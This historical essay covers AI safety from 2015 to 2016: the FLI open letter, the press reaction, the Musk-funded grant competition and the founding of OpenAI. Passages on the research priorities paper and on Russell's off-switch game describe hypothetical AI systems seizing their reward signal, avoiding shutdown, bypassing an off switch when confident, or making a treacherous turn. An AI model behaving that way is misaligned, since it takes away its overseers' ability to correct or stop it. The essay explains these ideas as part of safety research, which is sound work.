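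Validity is difficult because nobody can write down everything people value. Even a body of law would not be enough, since legislators assume that people with common sense will interpret it. In reinforcement learning, a very capable agent may seize control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Russell and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers people's goals from their behavior. They also ask whether a machine that has learned a human concept from examples will still apply it sensibly in situations unlike any of those examples. That question is more relevant today than the one about proofs, since current systems learn nearly all their concepts from examples.

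On security, Russell and colleagues propose defending against the AI system itself as well as against hackers. If no container could hold every possible AI, engineers might design the AI and its container together, so that each made up for the other's weaknesses. On control, they discuss Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being shut down. They call a system without this tendency "corrigible", a term from a paper by Soares and others, and think it may be possible to design goals that make a system corrigible.

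"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the 2015 paper that accompanied the open letter, argues that research on these risks is justified if the chance of creating human-level AI is more than negligible, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. It adds that confident experts have been wrong before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument supports the modest amount of research the paper called for. It can't settle how much is enough, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and nobody had comparable figures for AI.

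Much of the long-term half of the document came from the two small institutes that had studied the subject for years. MIRI wrote several overviews of its research for the conference and noted with satisfaction that the document cited its work extensively. In 2013 MIRI had struggled to interest accomplished researchers in the problems it studied, but two years later the AAAI's magazine published an article that included them, with Russell as first author.

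### The headlines

Press coverage made a mild letter sound dire. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* was one of the calmer headlines. Popular Science attacked CNET and the BBC for presenting the letter as a plan to protect humanity from machines without interviewing anyone who had worked on it. Krakovna told the magazine she was alarmed. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people, and the press had made the letter seem more like an admission of guilt. In an essay for Edge, Tegmark invited readers to look at the letter and wonder how journalists could call it "apocalyptic" within a day.

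The journalists had misread the letter, but they were right that its organisers were worried about superintelligence. Tegmark had co-written the much more alarming article of May 2014. On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research and talked about disasters from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science then added a note to its article, admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The letter's careful wording persuaded researchers who read it, but most other people saw only the famous names and already knew what Musk and Hawking thought.

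### Premature, or a distraction

In an essay of 28 January, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the enslavement or destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" (Littman 2015). He accepted that computers were improving quickly, but thought that an intelligence explosion contradicted what scientists know about computation. Faster computers need factories, materials and money as well as clever designs, and physics limits how fast a transistor can be. He also pointed out that many of the problems people associate with intelligence belong to a class called NP-complete, for which nobody has found a method that is always fast. People cope by using simplified pictures of the world, which are quick but inaccurate.

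That last observation weakens Littman's case. If human beings manage with rough approximations, a machine could surpass them with better ones, without solving the problems exactly. His point about factories and money is stronger, because it gives a good reason to expect AI to improve over years rather than overnight, a possibility Legg had also allowed for in 2011. But his argument is about the speed of the change. A superintelligence that took twenty years to arrive would still have to be controlled, so most of the long-term research priorities would still be needed.

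Tegmark's essay for Edge didn't really answer Littman either. He told people who thought superintelligence impossible that the brain is an arrangement of quarks and electrons, and that no law of physics rules out a cleverer arrangement. This shows that such a machine could exist, but not whether it could rapidly improve itself. He told people who thought superintelligence too far off that most AI researchers at the conference put the chance of human-level AI within our lifetime above 50 per cent. But the organisers had chosen those researchers partly for their interest in the question, so they weren't a random sample. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told The New Yorker there was a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never come.

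By contrast, CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), agreed in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* with most experts that human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries, and said researchers would need the time. This is a better reply to sceptics because it doesn't depend on any forecast, though it gives little reason to hurry.

Other researchers thought talk of superintelligence drew attention away from dangers that already existed. Boris Katz of MIT told the Washington Post that people were building "superstupid entities" and giving them too much power. The newspaper gave the example of the 2010 stock market crash, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points in minutes, partly because of automated trading. Selman thought a few people should study runaway AI, much as a few physicists calculate the effects of unlikely cosmic disasters.

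The research priorities document already addressed much of this criticism. Katz was describing systems that follow badly chosen rules, which Russell and colleagues list under validity as a short-term problem. A better way of specifying what a trading program should do might also help with a far more capable system. Russell and colleagues also "vigorously" rejected the charge that their agenda was anti-AI, arguing that researchers have a duty to make sure their work does good. Bostrom, by contrast, told The New Yorker he feared that researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". The letter was broad enough for anyone to support, so its signatories could pick the problems they already liked.

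### The institute's later letters

The institute's next letter, released on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, addressed a nearer danger. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that act beyond meaningful human control. The signatories feared an arms race that would make such weapons cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. The January research priorities had treated a ban as an open question, including whether anybody could define or enforce one. The technology site eTeknix counted over 1,000 experts among the signatories, but it confused the two letters. In September 2026 the institute was still pressing for a treaty, and it co-sponsored a New York forum where ministers called for negotiations to begin that November.

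The institute, which now has more than 35 full-time staff, has since dropped its cautious 2015 wording on advanced AI. Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* contrasts the upbeat January 2015 letter with one from March 2023, which described laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". The 2023 letter called on them to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. In autumn 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed this call, about twelve times as many as signed the 2015 letter.

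## The 2015 grant competition paid for by Elon Musk

Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute on 15 January 2015, which let it pay for the kind of research its open letter had recommended. The institute set aside $6 million for an open competition, received about 300 proposals and announced 37 awards on 1 July. Nobody had run a sizeable competition for AI safety research before. MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), but researchers elsewhere had almost nowhere to apply for funding.

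Musk gave the letter as his reason for funding the grants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He probably needed little persuading, since he had already invested in DeepMind to follow the technology closely.

### The call for proposals

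The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered funding for work on making AI more robust or beneficial, but not for work on making it more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. A project on a present-day problem could also qualify if solving the problem was likely to be an important first step. This allowance was generous, because a researcher can describe almost any work on reliable software as a first step.

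Small teams could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and anyone founding a centre for AI policy could ask for up to $1.5 million. The selection had two stages:

1. By 1 March, applicants for project grants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV. A panel picked the most promising.
2. By 17 May, those applicants sent full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Experts reviewed them in confidence, and in late June a panel ranked them and adjusted the budgets.

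The money went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In this kind of account, a charity pays out grants on somebody else's recommendation, so the institute's list gives each award as an "amount recommended".

The tight timetable caused confusion. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible, or whether they were supposed to negotiate with their universities over a 15 per cent limit on overheads. The institute also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although it had originally given that figure as the bottom of the range. Three of the winning projects had budgets between $98,000 and $100,000.

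GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the rounds, and suggests that budget pressure may have contributed. It adds that the withdrawals may partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. These explanations are guesses, because nobody asked the people who withdrew. But deep learning was clearly rare among the winners, since only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network, the technology behind today's leading AI systems.

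### Why Open Philanthropy added money

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000. It had made AI risk a priority that March and had followed the competition from the start. One of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped review the first round. By May, Open Philanthropy's staff thought $6 million would leave several promising proposals without funding, and they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. They settled the exact sum at the panel's meeting in June.

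GiveWell's reasons included the $6 million cap on Musk's contribution, which seemed unlikely to be raised. Its staff also cared about the competition as a whole, because a talented newcomer whose good proposal failed to win funding might give up on AI safety.

Another reason was that the institute had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If $500,000 of the first year's $2 million had gone to one-year projects, the institute would have had no projects to spend that $500,000 on in the second year, since all the winners started at about the same time. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for the shorter projects. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped to rearrange budgets so that other projects fitted the rule.

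Open Philanthropy complained that its partner, the Future of Life Institute, was asking it for money while also advising it on the quality of the proposals. Its staff also found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's estimate had led them to expect. The staff disclosed their own conflicts of interest too. MIRI had submitted two proposals, and its director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who did much of the work of running the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in GiveWell's decisions about the grant. Such ties were hard to avoid in so small a field, but they meant that some funders knew the people requesting money very well.

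### Who got the money

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every award. The 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total, and the institute could provide only about 6 per cent of that. It funded 37 of them (12 per cent).

The awards add up to $6,704,830, though the institute gives the total as $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million on the current page for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The median award was $125,000. The mean was about $181,000, pulled up by the largest grant, $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom for a research centre. The smallest grant, $20,000, went to Kaj Sotala for a project on teaching AI systems human values by having them learn concepts as people do.

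Sorted by their main subject, the awards divide as follows.

| Kind of work | Awards | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical computer science | 24 | $3,831,833 | 57% |
| Law, policy and strategy | 6 | $2,022,872 | 30% |
| Conferences, education and outreach | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Economics | 2 | $276,318 | 4% |
| Philosophy and ethics | 1 | $125,000 | 2% |
| **Total** | **37** | **$6,704,830** | **100%** |

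Some of these classifications are debatable. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University received $200,000 to build a system that makes moral judgements, using methods from philosophy and psychology as well as computer science. His grant is classed as technical here because the aim was a working system, but classing it as philosophy would raise philosophy's share to about 5 per cent. Bostrom received three quarters of the money for law, policy and strategy. The institute had expected to spend about 15 per cent on education but spent less than half of that.

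### The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre

Bostrom's grant was the only one for a centre, and it was for the maximum amount the rules allowed. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the proposal for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre to develop policies for governments and companies. The applicants argued that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after the technology was in use. They said that safety measures for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so somebody had to work them out in advance.

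By the autumn of 2016 the centre had produced three papers, all with authors from FHI but none from Cambridge. Bostrom wrote about what might follow if AI developers shared their work openly, Toby Ord drafted a comparison with the making of the atomic bomb, and Stuart Armstrong wrote the paper on interruptible agents with DeepMind. Some of the centre's other projects had little to do with superintelligence, including several weeks of work on the future of blockchains, the technology behind Bitcoin. Cambridge's main contribution was to set up the Leverhulme Centre.

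The most lasting result came from a small group studying the global politics of AI, which Carrick Flynn of the centre was setting up with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. The centre's work grew into the Governance of AI Program, or GovAI, which Dafoe and Bostrom directed together. GovAI studied how governments and AI companies might work together, and in March 2018 it published a report on China's AI strategy. But when the institute asked about advice for governments, GovAI researcher Jade Leung said the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations" for the near term.

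After three years, the $1.5 million grant had produced rather little compared with its proposal, which promised policies for governments to enact. It seems to have done more to start a field. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, so it survived when FHI closed three years later.

### Stuart Russell and the robot that is unsure

Stuart Russell received $342,727, the second-largest award. In *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, Kumar (2016) compares the difficulty of specifying a machine's goal to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for when everything he touched turned to gold. Russell proposed building machines that do not know exactly what the goal is and have to learn it from people.

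His group turned this into a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same world, and the person's reward function scores them both. The person knows this function, but the robot starts with a range of guesses about it and revises the probability of each as it watches what the person does.

Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the person does the task as well as possible while the robot watches. Russell's group proved that this isn't always the best strategy in the cooperative game. Someone who knows the robot is learning may do better to teach it, for instance by doing the task more slowly or in an exaggerated way to make its purpose obvious.

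The group then used the same idea on the off switch. Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth +10 to its owner if it is what the owner wants and −10 if it isn't. The robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is good. It can go ahead at once, or it can announce the plan and let the owner switch it off, which is worth 0. The owner judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. (The numbers are illustrative.)

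- If the robot goes ahead, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it asks first, a good plan survives 90 per cent of the time and a bad one slips through 10 per cent of the time, so it expects 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though its only goal is the owner's reward. A robot that was certain its plan was good would expect 10 from going ahead and only 9 from asking, so it would bypass the switch. In this example, it would do so whenever it was more than 90 per cent sure of its plan, because the owner is only 90 per cent reliable. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone only if it stays unsure enough, and a very capable machine that had watched people for years might not. Such a machine might also be confidently wrong if its original guesses did not include the true goal.

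Today's leading AI systems also learn from people's ratings of their answers. But developers usually train them to score highly on a fixed estimate of what the raters like, which removes the uncertainty that made Russell's robot accept being switched off.

The grant also brought in students. About 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates took Russell's course on the subject at Berkeley in the spring of 2016 and kept meeting weekly afterwards. That summer Open Philanthropy gave Russell over $5.5 million, about sixteen times the original award, for a research centre.

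### Three other grants

Percy Liang of Stanford, who received $255,160, was the sort of mainstream machine learning researcher the Future of Life Institute most wanted to attract. The institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* gives Liang's argument that existing methods concentrate on matching the answers in the training data, so a self-driving system could pass its tests without having learned why people wanted those answers. In 2016, Liang and a doctoral student, Jacob Steinhardt, published a method for estimating how often a model will be wrong in unfamiliar conditions without being given the right answers. It works only if certain statistical relationships stay the same in the new conditions. In February 2018 the institute still described the larger aim, a new generation of algorithms that "fail gracefully", as a plan.

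AI Impacts, a project to forecast the arrival and effects of human-level AI, received $49,310. It was already comparing the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and collecting cases of sudden jumps in other technologies. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the award and a smaller one from FHI would together pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. That year AI Impacts helped survey several hundred machine learning researchers on when machines would outperform people, and its later surveys are among the most widely quoted on the question.

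A project by Alex Aiken, also at Stanford, seems to have led to much less. Aiken received $100,813 to write AI programs together with formal proofs that they were correct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* describes the plan in detail but lists no papers or events, whereas Russell's page lists dozens. Perhaps nobody updated Aiken's. Even complete success would have had a limited effect, because Aiken planned to verify four standard methods for calculating with probabilities, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that do not depend on them. The proofs would also have helped only with verification, not validity.

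### How much was about superintelligence

At least eight of the 37 projects dealt directly with AI at or beyond human level, judging by the applicants' summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and on its current programme page. They include projects by Bostrom's centre, Russell, AI Impacts and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, who received $250,000. Seth Baum proposed to map the steps by which people might build a superintelligence and estimate how likely each was. Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, wanted to keep self-improving machines benevolent by testing each small change against experience, because they thought mathematical proofs about such machines relied on unrealistic assumptions.

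Together these eight received about $2.6 million, or 39 per cent of the money. Without Bostrom's centre, the share falls to 21 per cent. Most of the rest went to work on problems that already existed, such as financial trading programs, autonomous weapons and AI systems that cannot explain their decisions.

This breadth helped the institute recruit people who did not share its founders' fears. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the AAAI, accepted $200,000 to study how an AI system can act cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee. In a statement that Etopia News (2015) reprinted, he welcomed the grants but complained that an article about them on the technology site CNET spread misleading ideas about AI. His project could still help control a superintelligence, since a machine that asks for help in unfamiliar situations is safer at any level of ability. But the list of grants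 included little research on the treacherous turn that Bostrom had described.

### New people, or work already under way

The grants for Bostrom's centre and Fallenstein's project together made up 26 per cent of the money, and both went to institutes that had worked on the risks from advanced AI for years. Fallenstein proposed continuing "our preliminary efforts". Most of the technical awards, however, went to academics who had published little or nothing on the subject.

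Open Philanthropy, a funder of the competition, reviewed it after a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) lists four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Eight awards had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. They would probably have done something similar anyway. Open Philanthropy's staff would not have wanted to fund the six policy and strategy projects themselves. They were somewhat surprised by how little many projects cost. A number of three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than the staff would have expected one graduate student to cost.

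They had also become more worried that some applicants had put a safety label on work they would have done anyway. The institute's generous rule about first steps made this easy, and good applicants had good reason to do it. By then the institute had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, but those figures don't show whether the work was relabelled, because relabelled research also produces papers and the workshops included some that grantees had only attended.

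Open Philanthropy also estimated that about eight projects would not have been funded without its own $1,186,000. After a year, six of them were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy did not name the projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation. Lempel thought the money had been well spent but was less sure that his time had been.

These were rough judgements, as the staff acknowledged. Many came from Dewey, who had helped to run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy and so was partly judging his own work. The verdict is easier to believe because it is not especially flattering. If it is right, about a third of the awards (13 of 37) were clearly worthwhile, which is respectable for a first attempt in a field where nobody knew which research would turn out to matter. One of the smaller grants, $50,000, went to Paul Christiano, then a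 student at Berkeley, to study machines that do what a human overseer would have told them to do. His later work on training AI with human feedback has influenced the field more than anything the larger grants produced.

The competition may also have affected government funding. In 2016 Russell persuaded an official at America's National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals. The official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, so the grants were at most part of the cause.

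### The rest of the $10 million

The money Musk pledged was paid out slowly. The institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, and about $2.6 million of that (89 per cent) went to the winners, mostly as first instalments. It funded longer projects through a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for the researchers to plan ahead and hire people.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's money on whichever areas proved most promising. It held a second competition in 2018, after Open Philanthropy had given it $100,000, mainly to run another call for technical proposals. The winners included Peter Stone of the University of Texas, who received $200,000 for work on safe robot behaviour, and Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who received $150,000 for work on fair cooperation. Dafoe's team at GovAI, which had grown out of the first round's largest grant,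 won money again. It is not clear how much of the second round's funding came from Musk's remaining $4 million, or whether the institute ever spent all of that money.

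## The founding of OpenAI

On 11 December 2015, a new non-profit laboratory called OpenAI announced that Elon Musk and other donors had committed $1 billion to it, a hundred times what Musk had pledged to the Future of Life Institute that January. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of Y Combinator, wanted somebody other than Google to develop AGI first, and they wanted to spread its benefits widely. They discussed several rules to keep the laboratory from releasing anything dangerous, but none appeared in its certificate of incorporation or bylaws.

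The founding is unusually easy to follow because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman made years of the founders' private email public. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes dozens of the exhibits, and OpenAI published some of the same emails to answer Musk. The emails leave gaps because each side chose what helped its case and the founders also settled things by telephone.

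### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk traces OpenAI to his arguments with Larry Page, who ran Google and was then a friend. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk late into the night about AI, and came to think Page did not take its safety seriously enough. Metz, Weise and colleagues describe an argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, in front of some of the guests. Page looked forward to a time when people would merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk later said the insult was "the last straw".

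There was a moral argument for Page's view. If a digital mind could have experiences as valuable as a person's, favouring people simply because they are human might be a prejudice. But a machine such as Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maker could win a competition for resources without having valuable experiences, or any at all. Musk could therefore have accepted Page's moral point and still objected to the competition.

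OpenAI was Altman's idea. He proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015, so it cannot have begun with a quarrel that July. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013, which would fit better, and it may well have happened more than once. The quarrel helps to explain why Musk agreed to the proposal, but he also had other reasons to distrust Google, including its purchase of DeepMind and the SpaceX meeting in August 2015.

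### Altman's proposal

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If someone was going to develop it anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and try to hire many of the top fifty or so people in the field. The technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

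Altman's argument in the email is incomplete because it leaves out the possibility that a second well-funded laboratory could make everyone hurry, even if nobody can stop AI. Shane Legg had warned of such an arms race in 2011. Altman could have answered that Google was already moving fast and that a leading laboratory would have more influence over how AI turned out. That is a reasonable bet, but it depends on the new laboratory being more careful than Google and staying that way under competition.

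On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

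The plan did not explain what treating safety as a first-class requirement would involve. Its main safeguard was to separate building the technology from deciding how to use it. The head of the research team would probably not be one of the five people making those decisions. The researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, so their wealth would not depend on what they built and they would have less reason to rush a release. But the five had all made their careers in American technology companies, none was an AI researcher, and the plan gave the rest of the world no way to replace them.

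### The second key

In October Altman suggested a Safety Board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Some missile systems similarly require two officers to turn their keys. Altman and Musk would be the first two members, and they might add three more over the following year. Musk replied that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

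Requiring a second approval adds safety only if it comes from someone else. Altman and Musk were also going to lead the laboratory, so until the other members joined, they would have controlled both approvals.

By 20 November Altman had a different version, which gave the job to the board of directors. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The first directors would be Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students Google had hired with Geoffrey Hinton. The board planned to elect two outsiders later.

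Altman's rule left open who would decide that a technology was dangerous enough to go to the board. If the researchers decided, the directors would hear only about dangers the researchers had noticed. DeepMind's agreement with Google had left a similar question open about AGI. Altman's rule covered release but not training or testing. That was a natural choice in 2015, when the obvious danger was somebody misusing published software, but Bostrom's treacherous turn could happen inside the laboratory, before any release.

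Musk did not mention the safety rule in his reply that day. He thought that the plan made the laboratory sound like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and that paying a non-profit's staff partly in Y Combinator shares "muddies the alignment of incentives". He wrote that a standard C corp (an ordinary American company with shareholders) alongside a non-profit would probably be better.

Musk soon seems to have changed his mind. In another email that month he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (an American tax-exempt charity) devoted to "the positive advent of strong AI distributed widely to humanity". He mentioned a good call with Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, who was recruiting the team. Brockman wrote to Musk about a call on 22 November, so this email probably came after the first. Musk suggested the name Freemind, to contrast with what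 he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) quoted only the first email as evidence of what he wanted in November 2015.

### The announcement

Musk told Altman on 8 December that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. On the morning of 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the OpenAI team, and asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. Sutskever did not give Altman his final answer until the day of the launch. Brockman later recorded that salaries of $175,000 went up by $100,000 the next day.

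*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) republished the full text for the Future of Life Institute that day. Sutskever was research director, Brockman chief technology officer, and Altman and Musk co-chairs. The rest of the founding team were seven engineers and scientists, and Yoshua Bengio was one of five advisers. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish their work and share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They wrote that the world would therefore need a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They did not mention a safety board, a consent rule or a programme of safety research. Nobody on the founding team had come from the institutes that studied AI risk.

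The announcement did contain one safety condition, the word "safely". The founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the phrase the next day. The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December did not include "safely", so somebody added it in the last three days before the announcement. OpenAI (2015) still has the announcement on its website, but by June 2026 the sentence ended "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Whoever removed "safely" may only have wanted to tidy an awkward phrase, but the edit also removed the safety limit on distribution.

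### What reached the legal documents

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and adopted its bylaws on 4 January 2016. Both documents are attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's charity regulator.

The company's specific purpose, according to its short certificate, is to fund the research, development and distribution of technology related to AI. The certificate also commits the company to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and rules out organising it for anyone's private gain. It does not mention safety or AGI.

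The Verge's list of exhibits, by contrast, describes the certificate of 8 December 2015 as giving a purpose of ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and mentions efforts to develop such technology safely. Those words are not in the certificate that OpenAI filed in 2015 and almost certainly come from a later version. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a petition against OpenAI's restructuring, cites articles that OpenAI amended in April 2020. Attributing the later wording to 2015 makes safety look like part of the original legal purpose. It also makes the original commitment to openness look weaker, because the later wording only requires the company to "seek to distribute" its technology, whereas the 2015 certificate mentions open source.

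The eleven pages of bylaws are general enough to suit almost any charity. They cover meetings, audits, executive pay, grants and conflicts of interest, but not the Safety Board or the consent rule. The directors could set up advisory committees, but those could only make recommendations and carry out the board's decisions. OpenAI did not file its employment contracts with the regulator, so the contracts may still have mentioned the consent rule, even though the bylaw they referred to did not exist.

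The directors still had authority over everything OpenAI did, so they could have stopped a release at any time. But Altman's plan would have kept a dangerous technology inside the laboratory until the board agreed to release it, while the bylaws that OpenAI adopted allowed its release unless a director heard about it in time and persuaded the others to object.

Even a safety rule in the bylaws would have been easy to remove, because only the company's members could amend the bylaws and the directors were the only members. The 2017 form lists three directors: Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer. It does not list Sutskever or the two planned outsiders. Any two of the three directors made a quorum and, if they agreed, could change the bylaws or dismiss the third.

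OpenAI's legal form made it harder to use the laboratory for private profit. OpenAI had no shares, so no owner could overrule its leaders as Google could overrule DeepMind's, and its certificate of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable purposes. This did not help if the directors made a bad decision about safety or if the money ran short.

### A billion dollars, promised and paid

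Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. The announcement named nine donors, including Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud computing business, and said OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

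In February 2016, Altman told Musk that they would need more money than he had budgeted for, because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years. Altman would give $10 million a year and other donors $5 million a year, bringing the planned total to $105 million, close to the original figure.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's first target, 2015 | $100 million |
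| Pledge announced in December 2015 | $1 billion |
| Three-year plan of February 2016 | $105 million |
| Musk's payments, according to press reports of the trial | $38 million |
| Musk's payments, according to OpenAI | under $45 million |
| Other donors' payments, according to OpenAI | over $90 million |

The last two figures come from *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a blog post in which OpenAI (2024) answered his first lawsuit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives the $38 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's ceiling. Musk wrote on social media in 2023 that he had donated about $100 million, but nothing in the exhibits supports a figure that high. His adviser Jared Birchall counted $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017 up to August. Together the donors gave the non-profit roughly $130 million, about 13 per cent of the pledge. Taken literally,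 Musk's promise to cover the rest would have left him owing around $900 million.

The money also arrived slowly. OpenAI received its first assets on 7 January 2016, but it did not apply for tax exemption until September and got it in November. In July, Birchall told Musk that the first quarterly payment had not gone out because OpenAI had no suitable entity to receive it. Musk wrote, "My credibility is at stake here," and Birchall reassured him that later money had reached OpenAI through YC Org, another charity. OpenAI's assets in 2016 also included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press article on ABC News based on the tax application.

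Some of OpenAI's early support came as computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised Musk one of the first units of a new supercomputer. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would test Microsoft's software and promote its cloud service to other researchers.

The founders' view of what AGI needed helps explain why $100 million had seemed a sensible target. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that the main obstacle was a lack of key ideas, which come from top people, and that large computing clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he thought that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI says it realised early in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, which was more than the full pledge.

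### Would spreading AI make it safer?

The founders' main idea about safety was that no single person or company should control AGI. Altman wrote in June 2015 that the "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. Brockman explained why in an answer he drafted for the magazine *Wired* in March 2016, writing that if many AI agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

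The argument works best if the danger is a dictator, or a company that uses its AI to dominate everyone else. It assumes that defending is about as easy as attacking, which isn't always true. One person with an engineered virus could kill many people before a thousand well-meaning laboratories had made a vaccine. The argument also assumes that each AI does what its owner wants. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, giving one to every well-meaning person only creates more chances for a disaster.

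Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined two researchers, Dr Good, who wants to test her AI thoroughly before switching it on, and Dr Amoral, who does not bother. In an even race, Dr Amoral finishes first because he skips the testing. The hope is that the best researchers join Dr Good and give her a long lead. But if she publishes her designs, Dr Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while she is still testing.

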